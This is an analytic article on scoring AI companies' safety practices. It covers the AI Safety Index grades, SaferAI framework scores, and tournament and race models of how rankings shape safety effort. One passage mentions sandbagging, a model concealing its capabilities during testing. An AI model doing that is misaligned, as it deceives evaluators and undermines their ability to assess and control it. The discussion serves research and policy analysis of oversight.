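# Scoring AI safety against peers: scorecards, leaderboards and their effect on incentives

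## What it means to score AI safety against peers

AI safety scoring means assessing the companies that build advanced AI, or the models they release, by how well they guard against harm. A scorecard is a published assessment of companies' safety practices, given as grades or percentages. A leaderboard is a regularly updated ranking of models by their results on the same tests. Both compare companies or models, so a result usually shows how well a company or model did both on its own and relative to its rivals.

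A company can rank first among its peers and still fall short of good practice. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with a C+. Its rank means that a panel of seven outside experts thought better of its safety practices than of any other company's. That is useful to someone choosing which of the nine to buy from or work for, but it would be just as true if all nine were reckless or all nine were excellent. The C+ shows how far short of good practice the panel thinks even the best company falls. Neither the rank nor the grade estimates how likely Anthropic's models are to contribute to a catastrophe, which is probably what a legislator would most like to know.

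Relative scoring means judging a company or model by comparing it with others. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of safety or risk that a company must meet regardless of how others perform. A driving test has an absolute threshold, so every candidate on a given day can fail it, whereas a race always has a winner. The C+ falls between the two, because it comes from a fixed scale but a company faces no consequence for scoring below any particular point on it.

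A race to adequacy is competition in which companies stop increasing their safety effort once it looks acceptable beside their peers', even if the risk calls for more. It differs from a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safety to keep up, because no company has to cut anything. Effort may even rise for a while, as the worst companies catch up with the middling ones, and then level off too low.

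### Four ways comparison gets in

Ranking is the plainest way to score models against their peers. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety leaderboard, which combines four public test sets with one of its own. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), together they measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The leaderboard is based on scores, but a rank alone doesn't show how far apart models are, since the model in second place could be one point behind the leader or forty.

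A grade can also depend on a reference model, a chosen system whose test result is the standard for grading others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the reference model goes along with 20 harmful requests in 100, and that any model that halves this earns the top grade. A model that goes along with ten then gets full marks, but whether ten is tolerable depends on what the requests were for, which the grade doesn't reflect. The standard stays fixed, though arbitrary, if the grader keeps the same reference model for years, but it changes with the field if the grader keeps switching to newer ones.

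Scorers can also build a standard by combining the best practices of different peers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety policies of twelve companies for the non-profit SaferAI. Their "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found at any peer on every criterion. It was 51%, while the top company scored 34% and the median was 18%. A rule requiring every company to reach the ceiling would be demanding, since no company is close to it. But it would still leave out about half of what the criteria require, and those criteria adapt ordinary practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The ceiling is only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is too much.

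Finally, a company can compare itself with rivals by making a competitor-dependent commitment, a safety promise whose strength depends on what rival developers do. The comparison then affects what the company does as well as how it looks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, some of them citing competitors' conduct.

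If every company's safety got worse by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Neither would a grade against a reference model that the grader had just updated from the same field. A standard based on the best peers' practice would fall as that practice got worse, and the conditional promises would weaken because each company could point to the others. Only a standard fixed beforehand would show the decline.

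The Future of Life Institute intends its index to be such a yardstick. Reviewers worked from grading scales based on "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". People often turn the grades back into ranks, though, and the institute helps them do it. Its key findings open with the three companies that "stay on top" and go on to Meta's climb from sixth place to fourth. AFP, in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), called the index a "semiannual safety ranking". Ranks can hide changes in the grades, as when OpenAI kept second place while its grade fell from C+ to C. Still, the institute emphasizes comparison deliberately. In a two-page summary, it gives its aim as making safety practices "visible and comparable, creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

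### Safety frameworks, and why assessors fall back on comparison

Much of this scoring concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. Most frameworks work as if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company commits to protecting the model better against theft and misuse. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. California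 now requires large developers to publish a framework. Each developer still writes its own, but Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework.

A framework's thresholds appear absolute, but how fixed they are depends on their wording and on how often the company revises them. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed. Had OpenAI written "compared with other tools now available", every release by a rival would have made OpenAI's own next model look less dangerous. Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes often, and a revision may tighten a threshold or loosen it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework,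 five of them from February 2026 onwards.

There is no universal standard for an acceptable level of risk, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out, so each developer picks its own. It would be simpler if each developer stated what probability of what harm it will accept and then showed that its models stay below that, but most define their risk tolerance vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, with words like "severe" or "acceptable" in place of measurable conditions.

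Even if the companies named a number, it would be hard to check. Older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why that may not work for AI. Some possible harms are irreversible or global, so there might be no second attempt. New capabilities can arrive quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built safeguards for them. A model might also conceal what it can do during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, and that would make the measurement wrong. Controlled trials could help with part of the problem by measuring how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm, but the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models in its 2026 index.

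So assessors work with what they can see. Nobody can say with confidence how likely one company's model is to help somebody build a weapon, but anyone can check that the company hired outside testers and that its rival did not. The Future of Life Institute is open about this. It relies mainly on public information, it cannot verify what companies report, and it chose its indicators by "focusing where meaningful differences between companies were identifiable". That is a sensible way to build a scorecard, and it also tilts the thing towards comparison from the start, because a precaution that every company neglects, or keeps secret, shows no differences. Spending on security against the theft of models is one item that the institute says it cannot assess. (The tilt is not total. The index does have an indicator for the human trials that nobody ran.)

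### The race to the top, and the worry about it

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric partly so that comparing companies would help raise standards. Many AI companies want people to see them as responsible, they argue, so they dislike getting a poor grade or seeing a rival become "best in class". Companies could respond by improving their frameworks, which could lead rivals to do the same and raise standards across the industry in a "race to the top". They think this is more likely where the grades are public and people accept the grading as legitimate. Stelling and colleagues add a mechanism that depends less on companies' concern for their reputation. Once one company has published detailed thresholds or hired outside auditors, the others have a harder time calling such steps impractical.

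The legitimacy of this scoring is already in dispute. Mistral, the French company that came last in the 2026 index, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. According to the same article, several of the reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. A company has little reason to improve its score if it can easily dismiss the reviewers.

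Some testimony suggests that the pressure works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its company survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half of the companies now answer it, after almost no interest at first. This is weak support because Tegmark has a stake in the answer, and because taking part in the survey is itself one of the index's indicators, so companies may fill it in partly for the credit.

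The opposing worry also assumes that companies care how they look. A company can look responsible by staying slightly safer than its peers, even if their safety is poor. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report includes a criticism of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

The 2024 rubric has a partial defence against this, because its grades refer to the stakes. An A requires effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes", and a framework does not earn a high mark for credibility just by following current best practice. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone could formally verify that they were safe. On a scale like that, the leading company can still get a D. The D gives it a reason to keep improving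 if customers, recruits and officials respond to the grade, but not if they respond to its rank instead. The two views mainly disagree about which of these will happen, and no wording of a rubric can settle that.

### What would tell the two apart

Both views predict that companies with bad grades will improve, since even a race to adequacy requires them to become adequate. Their improvement is therefore poor evidence for either view.

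Measuring the field against fixed criteria is more informative, particularly at the top. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and 2.66 a year later. The institute changed some of its indicators in between, and models became far more capable, so the similar scores don't necessarily mean that Anthropic made no progress. If reviewers judge effort against the stakes, a company has to improve just to keep its grade. Tracking particular practices from year to year would show more clearly than an overall score whether a company had improved.

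A rising score would not prove that safety had improved either, because the score doesn't measure all of it. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it stands for, and a company can do this without being dishonest. For example, it can move staff from unscored to scored work, which raises its grade but may reduce safety overall. Catching this takes evidence that the company was not preparing for, such as incident records, leaks, tests it had not seen, or an audit with access to confidential files. Such audits may become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

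The sharpest disagreement is about how the leader behaves. In a race to the top, the leading company keeps improving because a rival may overtake it or because a grade of C+ still leaves room for improvement. In a race to adequacy, it eases off once its lead is comfortable. The leader's behavior when no rival is close would be the most telling evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because scores are only one of the pressures on a company. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, which they might have done without any scorecard. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause while it held first place, but the race to build more capable models explains that at least as well as a comfortable lead does.

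## How comparison with rivals changes the reward for safety work

Economists call a contest a tournament when its rewards depend on rank and not on the margin of victory. For example, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, cuts payments to its worst-ranked hospitals. Lazear and Rosen (1981) built the standard model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills haven't changed. In their model, the president's salary is a prize that matters mostly because it motivates the vice-presidents who still hope to win it. A company that wants to top a safety ranking is in a similar position, and the model can be used to work out the point at which it will stop adding effort.

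### Where effort stops in a contest

In the two-player version, each contestant chooses how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice. A contestant's score is its effort plus some luck, and the higher score wins. More effort improves the odds, but each extra unit costs more than the one before, so a contestant stops when the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. For two evenly matched contestants, that happens where

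$$C'(s) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0).$$

Here $s$ is effort, $C'(s)$ is the cost of one more unit of effort, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the winner's and loser's prizes. $g(0)$ is the probability density of the difference in the contestants' luck, evaluated at zero. It is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when both contestants have tried equally hard.

The equation does not include how much effort the job needs. An employer can correct for this by setting a prize gap that produces the right amount of effort, and Lazear and Rosen show that competition for workers pushes employers to do so. In AI safety, nobody sets the gap, which is whatever extra customers, recruits and goodwill from officials first place happens to bring.

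A made-up example shows how far short this can fall. Suppose two AI companies gain one point for each unit of safety effort, and reaching $s$ points costs $s^2/200$, so one more point costs $s/100$. The risk warrants 80 points. First place is worth 20 more than second, in the same units as the cost. Luck in the scoring (a lenient reviewer, an easy test) gives the difference between the two scores a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. When the companies are tied, an extra point raises a company's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 (2% of 20). Each company therefore stops at about 40 points, where another point costs 0.4. That is half of what the risk warrants, and each company has spent 8 for an even chance of winning 20.

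If the noise doubles to 40, an extra point is worth half as much and effort drops to about 20. Better measurement therefore raises effort, and so does a bigger prize, but only up to a point. If the prize doubled to 40 instead, effort of 80 would require each company to spend 32 for an even chance of winning 40. That chance is worth only 20, so each company would do better not to try. Lazear and Rosen remark in a footnote that such contests work only when chance plays a significant part. A prize of 80 with noise of 40 would produce effort of 80, so a ranking can reach the right level, either because somebody who knows that level sets the prize accordingly or by accident.

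Competition produces less safety work when the companies are unequal. With the original prize and noise, a company with a 40-point head start wins about 98% of the time if both try equally hard, and an extra point from either company changes its chance of winning by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Both companies cut their effort to about 5. The leader is complacent and the rival has given up, both because neither can do much to change the result. If the head start consists of real safety work from earlier years, the leader ends up at 45 and its rival at 5.

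Lazear and Rosen's remedy is a handicap. Giving the weaker company 40 extra points would bring both back to 40 units of effort, but the ranking would no longer show which company was safer. A prize for the most improved company has some of the same effect without hiding the scores. The Future of Life Institute's attention to Meta's climb may have acted a little like such a prize.

### Paying for a pass instead

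Suppose instead that each company gets 10 if it meets a fixed standard, for the same total of 20 if both pass. When the test is exact, a company will do what it takes to pass as long as that costs no more than 10, so the reward can sustain a standard of at most about 45. Points above the standard earn nothing, so companies stop there, and a standard of 30 produces scores of 30. A standard of 80, the level needed for the risk, leads companies to do nothing, because passing would cost 32 and bring in 10. Whoever sets the standard at 80 has to make passing worth at least 32, through a reward or a penalty for failing.

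Noise also weakens thresholds. If the difference between two companies' scores has a standard deviation of 20, each score has a standard deviation of about 14, so 14 is the comparable figure for one company taking a test alone. With that much noise, a reward of 10 produces at most about 28 units of effort, wherever the bar is set. Noise does raise effort when the bar is low. A bar at 20 produces about 26 units, because companies leave themselves a margin. A larger reward can make up for the effort lost to noise. Lazear and Rosen point out that a fixed standard has the same incentive effects as an opponent, provided that the payer sets the standard and the reward correctly.

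These calculations assume that companies care about safety only for the prize, which is unfair to most real companies. A serious accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and some staff would want to prevent one anyway. If each point of safety is worth 0.3 to a company for reasons like these, it makes 30 units of effort with no scoring. The original ranking then raises its effort to about 70, and the exact threshold can raise it to about 75. Both still fall short of 80, but by much less than when the prize is the only motive, so what a scoring scheme has to achieve depends heavily on what companies would do without it.

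### What comparison can reveal

The threshold at 80 works only if somebody knows each company's score. Often nobody does, and then comparison has advantages. The simplest, from Lazear and Rosen, is that judging which of two people did better may be much cheaper than measuring how well either did. They also show that comparison removes the effect of luck that is common to everyone. Suppose somebody discovers a new way of tricking models into breaking their rules, and every company's test results get worse by the same amount. A company could then fail a fixed standard without having become careless, but its rank wouldn't change.

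If the companies in the worked example also face a shared shock that they cannot foresee, with a standard deviation of 30, a bar that pays 10 for a pass induces at most about 12 units of effort, because so much of the result is outside a company's control. The ranking still induces 40. But comparison also adds the rival's own luck, so it reduces the noise only if the shared shock varies more than each company's individual luck. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* contains a similar result, in which separate contracts do better than the best tournament when there is no shared shock but worse when the shared shock varies enough.

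Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that other people's results are useful only for what they reveal about the circumstances everyone faced, and that "competition per se is worthless". On this view, ranks have no special value. If every score fell by ten points, a grader might reasonably conclude that the test had become harder and adjust the grades without ranking anyone.

If every company's safety score falls, the cause may be a shock that affected them all, or they may all have become careless, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Even a shared shock may belong in a safety grade. If all models become more dangerous because they become more capable, adjusting the grades for that is fair to the companies, but the public still bears the extra risk. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, advises against fully removing the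 effects of oil prices from oil executives' pay. Executives don't control the price, but they should take it into account when they decide what to invest in. AI companies should likewise respond to rising danger by spending more on precautions or slowing down, and a purely relative grade gives them no reason to.

Regulators have used comparison to find out what firms can achieve. A local water monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator lets it pass them on to customers, and the regulator doesn't know how cheaply a well-run company could operate. Shleifer (1985) proposed setting each firm's price from the costs of similar firms, which is known as yardstick competition. In *Yardstick competition*, Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) describe how the regulator compares each firm with a "shadow firm", whose cost is the average of all the others. If three companies have costs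 of 10, 12 and 14 per unit, the cheapest may charge 13, the average of the other two, and earns 3. The middle one may charge 12 and breaks even, while the most expensive may charge 11 and loses 3. A firm's own costs never affect its price, so it keeps everything it saves. Shleifer shows that each firm then makes the socially efficient effort to cut costs.

The regulator doesn't have to guess the right cost in advance, and the target adjusts as circumstances change. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, count this automatic adjustment among the main attractions of relative rewards. It is probably also the best argument for scoring companies against their peers. If one AI company found a practical way to keep its models from helping with weapons, the standard for every other company would rise, even if no official had known this was possible.

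Yardstick competition carries over to safety only in part. It reaches the efficient result because a company keeps the full value of what it saves. A developer that makes a catastrophe less likely keeps very little of the value, because most of it goes to people who have never dealt with the developer. A regulator could correct this by charging each developer for the full expected harm from its models, but it would have to measure that harm first, and assessors turned to comparison partly because they couldn't measure it. Canoy and colleagues also require that the firms be comparable and that somebody can verify what they produce, and both conditions are much easier to meet for water companies than for AI developers.

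### Work that nobody scores

These calculations all treat safety as one quantity. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which anyone can measure well. In their central case, the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given to all the tasks, so paying more for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Holmström and Milgrom's model shows that the critics could be right to prefer a fixed salary.

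An AI company's safety staff can spend an hour on something reviewers will count, such as a published test, or on something reviewers can't assess, such as protecting the model against theft. If the hour costs the company the same either way and it has no other reason to prefer one, even a small reward for published tests will lead it to spend all of the hours on them. A larger reward makes the staff work harder, but the extra effort also goes into the tests.

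Holmström and Milgrom conclude from this that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it. In the extreme case, it is better to give no reward than to reward only some of the tasks. Holmström says in his lecture that this makes sense only if people do some of the work unrewarded. That may well be true at AI companies, where some people took the job because they worry about the risks. A strong reward for the visible part of safety could then reduce safety work overall, by drawing effort away from the rest.

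Holmström describes cheating in Atlanta schools after a federal law introduced rewards based on test scores. An investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on the 2009 tests, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. He also thinks that pressure for measurable results at BP's exploration arm was likely one of the causes of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Successful exploration is easy to count, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system appears to carry little risk, so people under pressure tend to put off such repairs.

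Fixed thresholds have this problem as much as rankings do, since a company can pass a test while neglecting everything the test leaves out. The problem may be somewhat worse with comparative scorecards because they tend to emphasise visible differences. One remedy is to measure more. Holmström and Milgrom suggest another, which is to weaken the reward for whatever competes with the neglected task. At an AI company, the task that competes most with neglected safety work is probably releasing the next model, and few scorecards can do much to weaken the reward for that.

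### Collusion, sabotage and the ratchet effect

In the original contest, each company spends 8 on effort and has an even chance of the prize. If neither made any effort, their chances would be the same and each would save the 8, so both would gain by agreeing not to try. One company could break the deal by making about 22 units of effort, which would raise its expected profit from 10 to about 15. But if its rival responded by returning to full competition, the company that broke the deal would earn about 8 less in every later round. The two companies could therefore keep the deal going if both cared enough about future profits.

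Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, analysed this danger for two identical firms that a regulator compares again and again. They found collusion harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. With nine companies on a scorecard and competition law in the background, a formal agreement to neglect safety is unlikely, though companies need no agreement to notice that nobody is trying very hard. A fixed bar removes this particular temptation, because a company that slacks off fails whatever its rivals do. (The companies can still lobby together for a low bar.)

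In a ranking, a contestant can also win by making its rival do worse, since a point off the rival's score is worth as much as a point added to its own. A mild way to do this is to refuse to help. Suppose a company discovers a technique that would add ten points to anyone's safety score. Keeping it secret raises the company's chance of winning the original contest from 50% to 69%, so giving it away lowers the company's expected reward by almost 4. Under a fixed threshold, sharing would not lower its reward at all. Holmström likewise warns that comparing people who work together harms cooperation. Canoy and colleagues say yardstick competition may also lead firms to invest less in things that benefit the whole industry. Research on making AI systems safe often has such shared benefits.

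Open attacks on rivals are harder to judge, because rankings encourage both harmful and useful ones. A company that publishes a way to break a competitor's safeguards damages the competitor's standing and may help people who want to misuse the model. It may also expose a real weakness that the competitor had preferred not to look for.

The ratchet effect is the tendency to hold back performance today because doing well raises tomorrow's target. A factory manager who beats the production plan by a fifth may see next year's plan raised by the same amount. Any standard that its best performer helps to set carries the same risk. If a regulator required every AI company to match the best practice found at any of them, the company with the best security team would have a reason not to show everything the team could do, since it would have to do as much every year afterwards.

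Comparison can also weaken the ratchet. In Shleifer's scheme, a firm's own results never enter its own target, so the firm gains nothing directly by holding back. Canoy and colleagues note that including a firm in its own average may make an important difference to its incentives. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that when firms' costs move together, a regulator who compares them does as well without long-term promises as with them, because rivals' results help to reveal what each firm can do. Long-term contracts still help where a firm can bear only a limited loss in any one period. Whether a peer-based safety standard suffers from the ratchet may therefore depend on whether the grader leaves each company out of its own benchmark.

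### When safety costs speed

Safety work may also delay a company, and being late can hurt it far more than a poor grade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

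Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of $n$ teams lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$, so the loss is $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at

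$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams settle at 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 0.2, which means 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to 60% for five teams and removes it altogether for two.

A safety score can be added to this model as an extra reward. Suppose a team earns 0.1 for total safety, win or lose, and proportionally less for partial safety. Two bitter rivals then settle at a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%. That reduction is well worth having, but the reward is a tenth of the value of winning the race safely, and a good grade seems unlikely to be worth that much to a company that expects to transform the economy.

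Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. Take two bitter rivals again with $\mu = 2$, so that capability matters more than before. If neither knows anything about capabilities, both take every precaution. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if both know everything it is 42%. In that last case the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A rival close behind could overtake by dropping a few precautions, and the leader has to drop enough of its own to make that not worth the rival's while. A big lead leaves room for caution. (Public knowledge isn't always the worst case: where both capability and enmity count for little, it can be safer than private knowledge.)

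This is the opposite of what happened in the safety contest, where a close race made both companies try harder and a 40-point lead made both relax. A company far ahead in capability has room to be careful, but if it is also far ahead in safety, it has less need to be. This is one reason the leader's behaviour is so hard to interpret.

Several of the race model's assumptions fit today's AI companies poorly. It assumes one finish line and one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and several sell similar products. Losing a month therefore matters less than in the model, unless a later advance gives one company a permanent lead. In the model, every precaution slows a company down, but some safety work improves the product, since customers want a system that does what they ask and doesn't leak their data. The model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers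 who could punish carelessness before a disaster.

Other differences from the model make the real situation look worse. Every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real company that underestimates the danger will cut more precautions than the model predicts, and if companies disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one has an advantage in the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their test results and can try one another's AI models on the day of release, so they are much closer to the case where everyone knows everything.

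## The AI Safety Index: letter grades for companies

The British government published 42 practices for developers of the most advanced AI in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. At its request, six companies released their own safety policies on the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared these policies with the government's practices. A group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for every practice that its policy clearly met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. Anthropic earned 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

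The government rather than the companies set the standard, so all six could have failed it. Every company met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which made the researchers suspect that the government had worded it too vaguely. No company invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had properly prepared to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse. The researchers hoped that the comparison would encourage a "race to the top", though they scored companies on what they had written down rather than what they did.

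One of the researchers, Zach Stein-Perlman, also ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their efforts to prevent extreme risks. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, a fair question about most scorecards. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still uses the site's list of companies' safety research and adds newer papers itself.

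### How reviewers arrive at a grade

The institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and has produced three more editions. The latest, from July 2026, has 37 indicators, each a collection of facts about the companies. Six concern how a company assesses the risks of its current models, nine concern harms that are already happening, and ten concern how openly it shares information. There are four each for its safety framework, its governance and its "existential safety", which means being prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

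The institute's staff collect facts from company documents, test results and news reports. They also send every company a survey, which in 2026 had 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they use their models internally. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each domain, although not every expert grades every domain. The experts can weigh the indicators however they like. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

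Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it contains four indicators or ten. A company gains 0.17 points overall by improving a whole letter in either information sharing or existential safety, though the improvement in existential safety is probably far harder to make and would matter more in a catastrophe.

The "absolute performance standards" in the grading sheets describe good practice rather than a level of risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on all four panels, proposed a risk-based standard in the press release for the December 2025 edition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him as wanting proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He says the companies admit the risk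 could be one in ten, or even one in three. One in ten is ten million times Russell's limit, though the companies' figures may not be yearly. If the index graded companies against that limit, all of them would presumably fail, and the grades would no longer distinguish careful companies from reckless ones.

Comparison also affects the grading itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the institute told the first panel to use an absolute scale "rather than just scoring companies relative to each other". Yet the same document criticises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for falling "significantly below industry standards". Reviewers who read about all the companies side by side can hardly avoid noticing which one did best.

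### Four editions

The institute has changed the companies, the panel and the indicators every time.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Indicators | Survey replies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Failing overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 7 | 42 | 2 | 2.13 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 1.55 (D+) | Meta |
| July 2025 | 7 | 6 | 33 | 3 | 2.64 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 1.76 (C-) | Zhipu AI, DeepSeek |
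| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 | 5 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.08 (C) | None |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7 | 37 | 5 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |

The original six companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The institute then added DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, one per edition. Four reviewers have taken part in every edition.

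The index's criteria changed most between the first two editions. The Future of Life Institute dropped indicators such as carbon offsets and replaced eight detailed indicators on safety frameworks with four broad headings from SaferAI. Anthropic's rise from 2.13 to 2.64 may therefore be due as much to the new criteria as to anything Anthropic did. In December 2025 the institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack and added three indicators for joining voluntary commitments. In July 2026 it added one indicator for serious safety incidents and one for military use.

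The last two editions are the easiest to compare. Eight companies appear in both, and all but Meta, which improved, scored lower in July 2026. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point. A ranking would not have shown this overall decline. The decline may partly reflect the two new indicators, which give reviewers more harm to consider. The panel also lost two members and gained one.

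### The grades of July 2026

No company got an A in anything.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
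| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades and rankings can make small differences look large. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since December was a drop of only 0.03 points that crossed the boundary at 2.3. (The institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place.) Meta's rise from sixth to fourth also looks larger than it was, because only 0.07 points separated those ranks in December. Meta gained 0.22 points, but xAI's sharp fall would have moved it up one rank anyway.

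Existential safety, the panel's greatest concern, was the weakest domain, with six of the nine companies failing it. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for it, and ranked them above the others only because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Anthropic has led all four editions of the index, but its grades in this domain were D+, D, D and D+.

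The leaders were also weak on checking their own work. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their external testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted with its own use of a model. It said that the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its staff.

Safety test results did not always match reports of real harm. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but one reviewer thought passing them showed only "basic functionality". The panel also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and others had contributed to suicides. It failed xAI on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

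### Keeping first place while retreating

The four highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the four that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Only companies that had made such pledges could weaken them, and of the other five, only xAI has published a safety framework.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same months, which is harder to explain. One reviewer wrote that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel also judged Anthropic's framework to be the most detailed of the nine companies', with clearer definitions, risk tiers and some outside review, and these strengths evidently outweighed the dropped pledge to pause. The design of the index may have helped. In December 2024 it had a separate indicator for "conditional pauses", which disappeared when the institute adopted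 SaferAI's broader headings. Reviewers could still mark a company down for dropping a pledge to pause, but they didn't have to.

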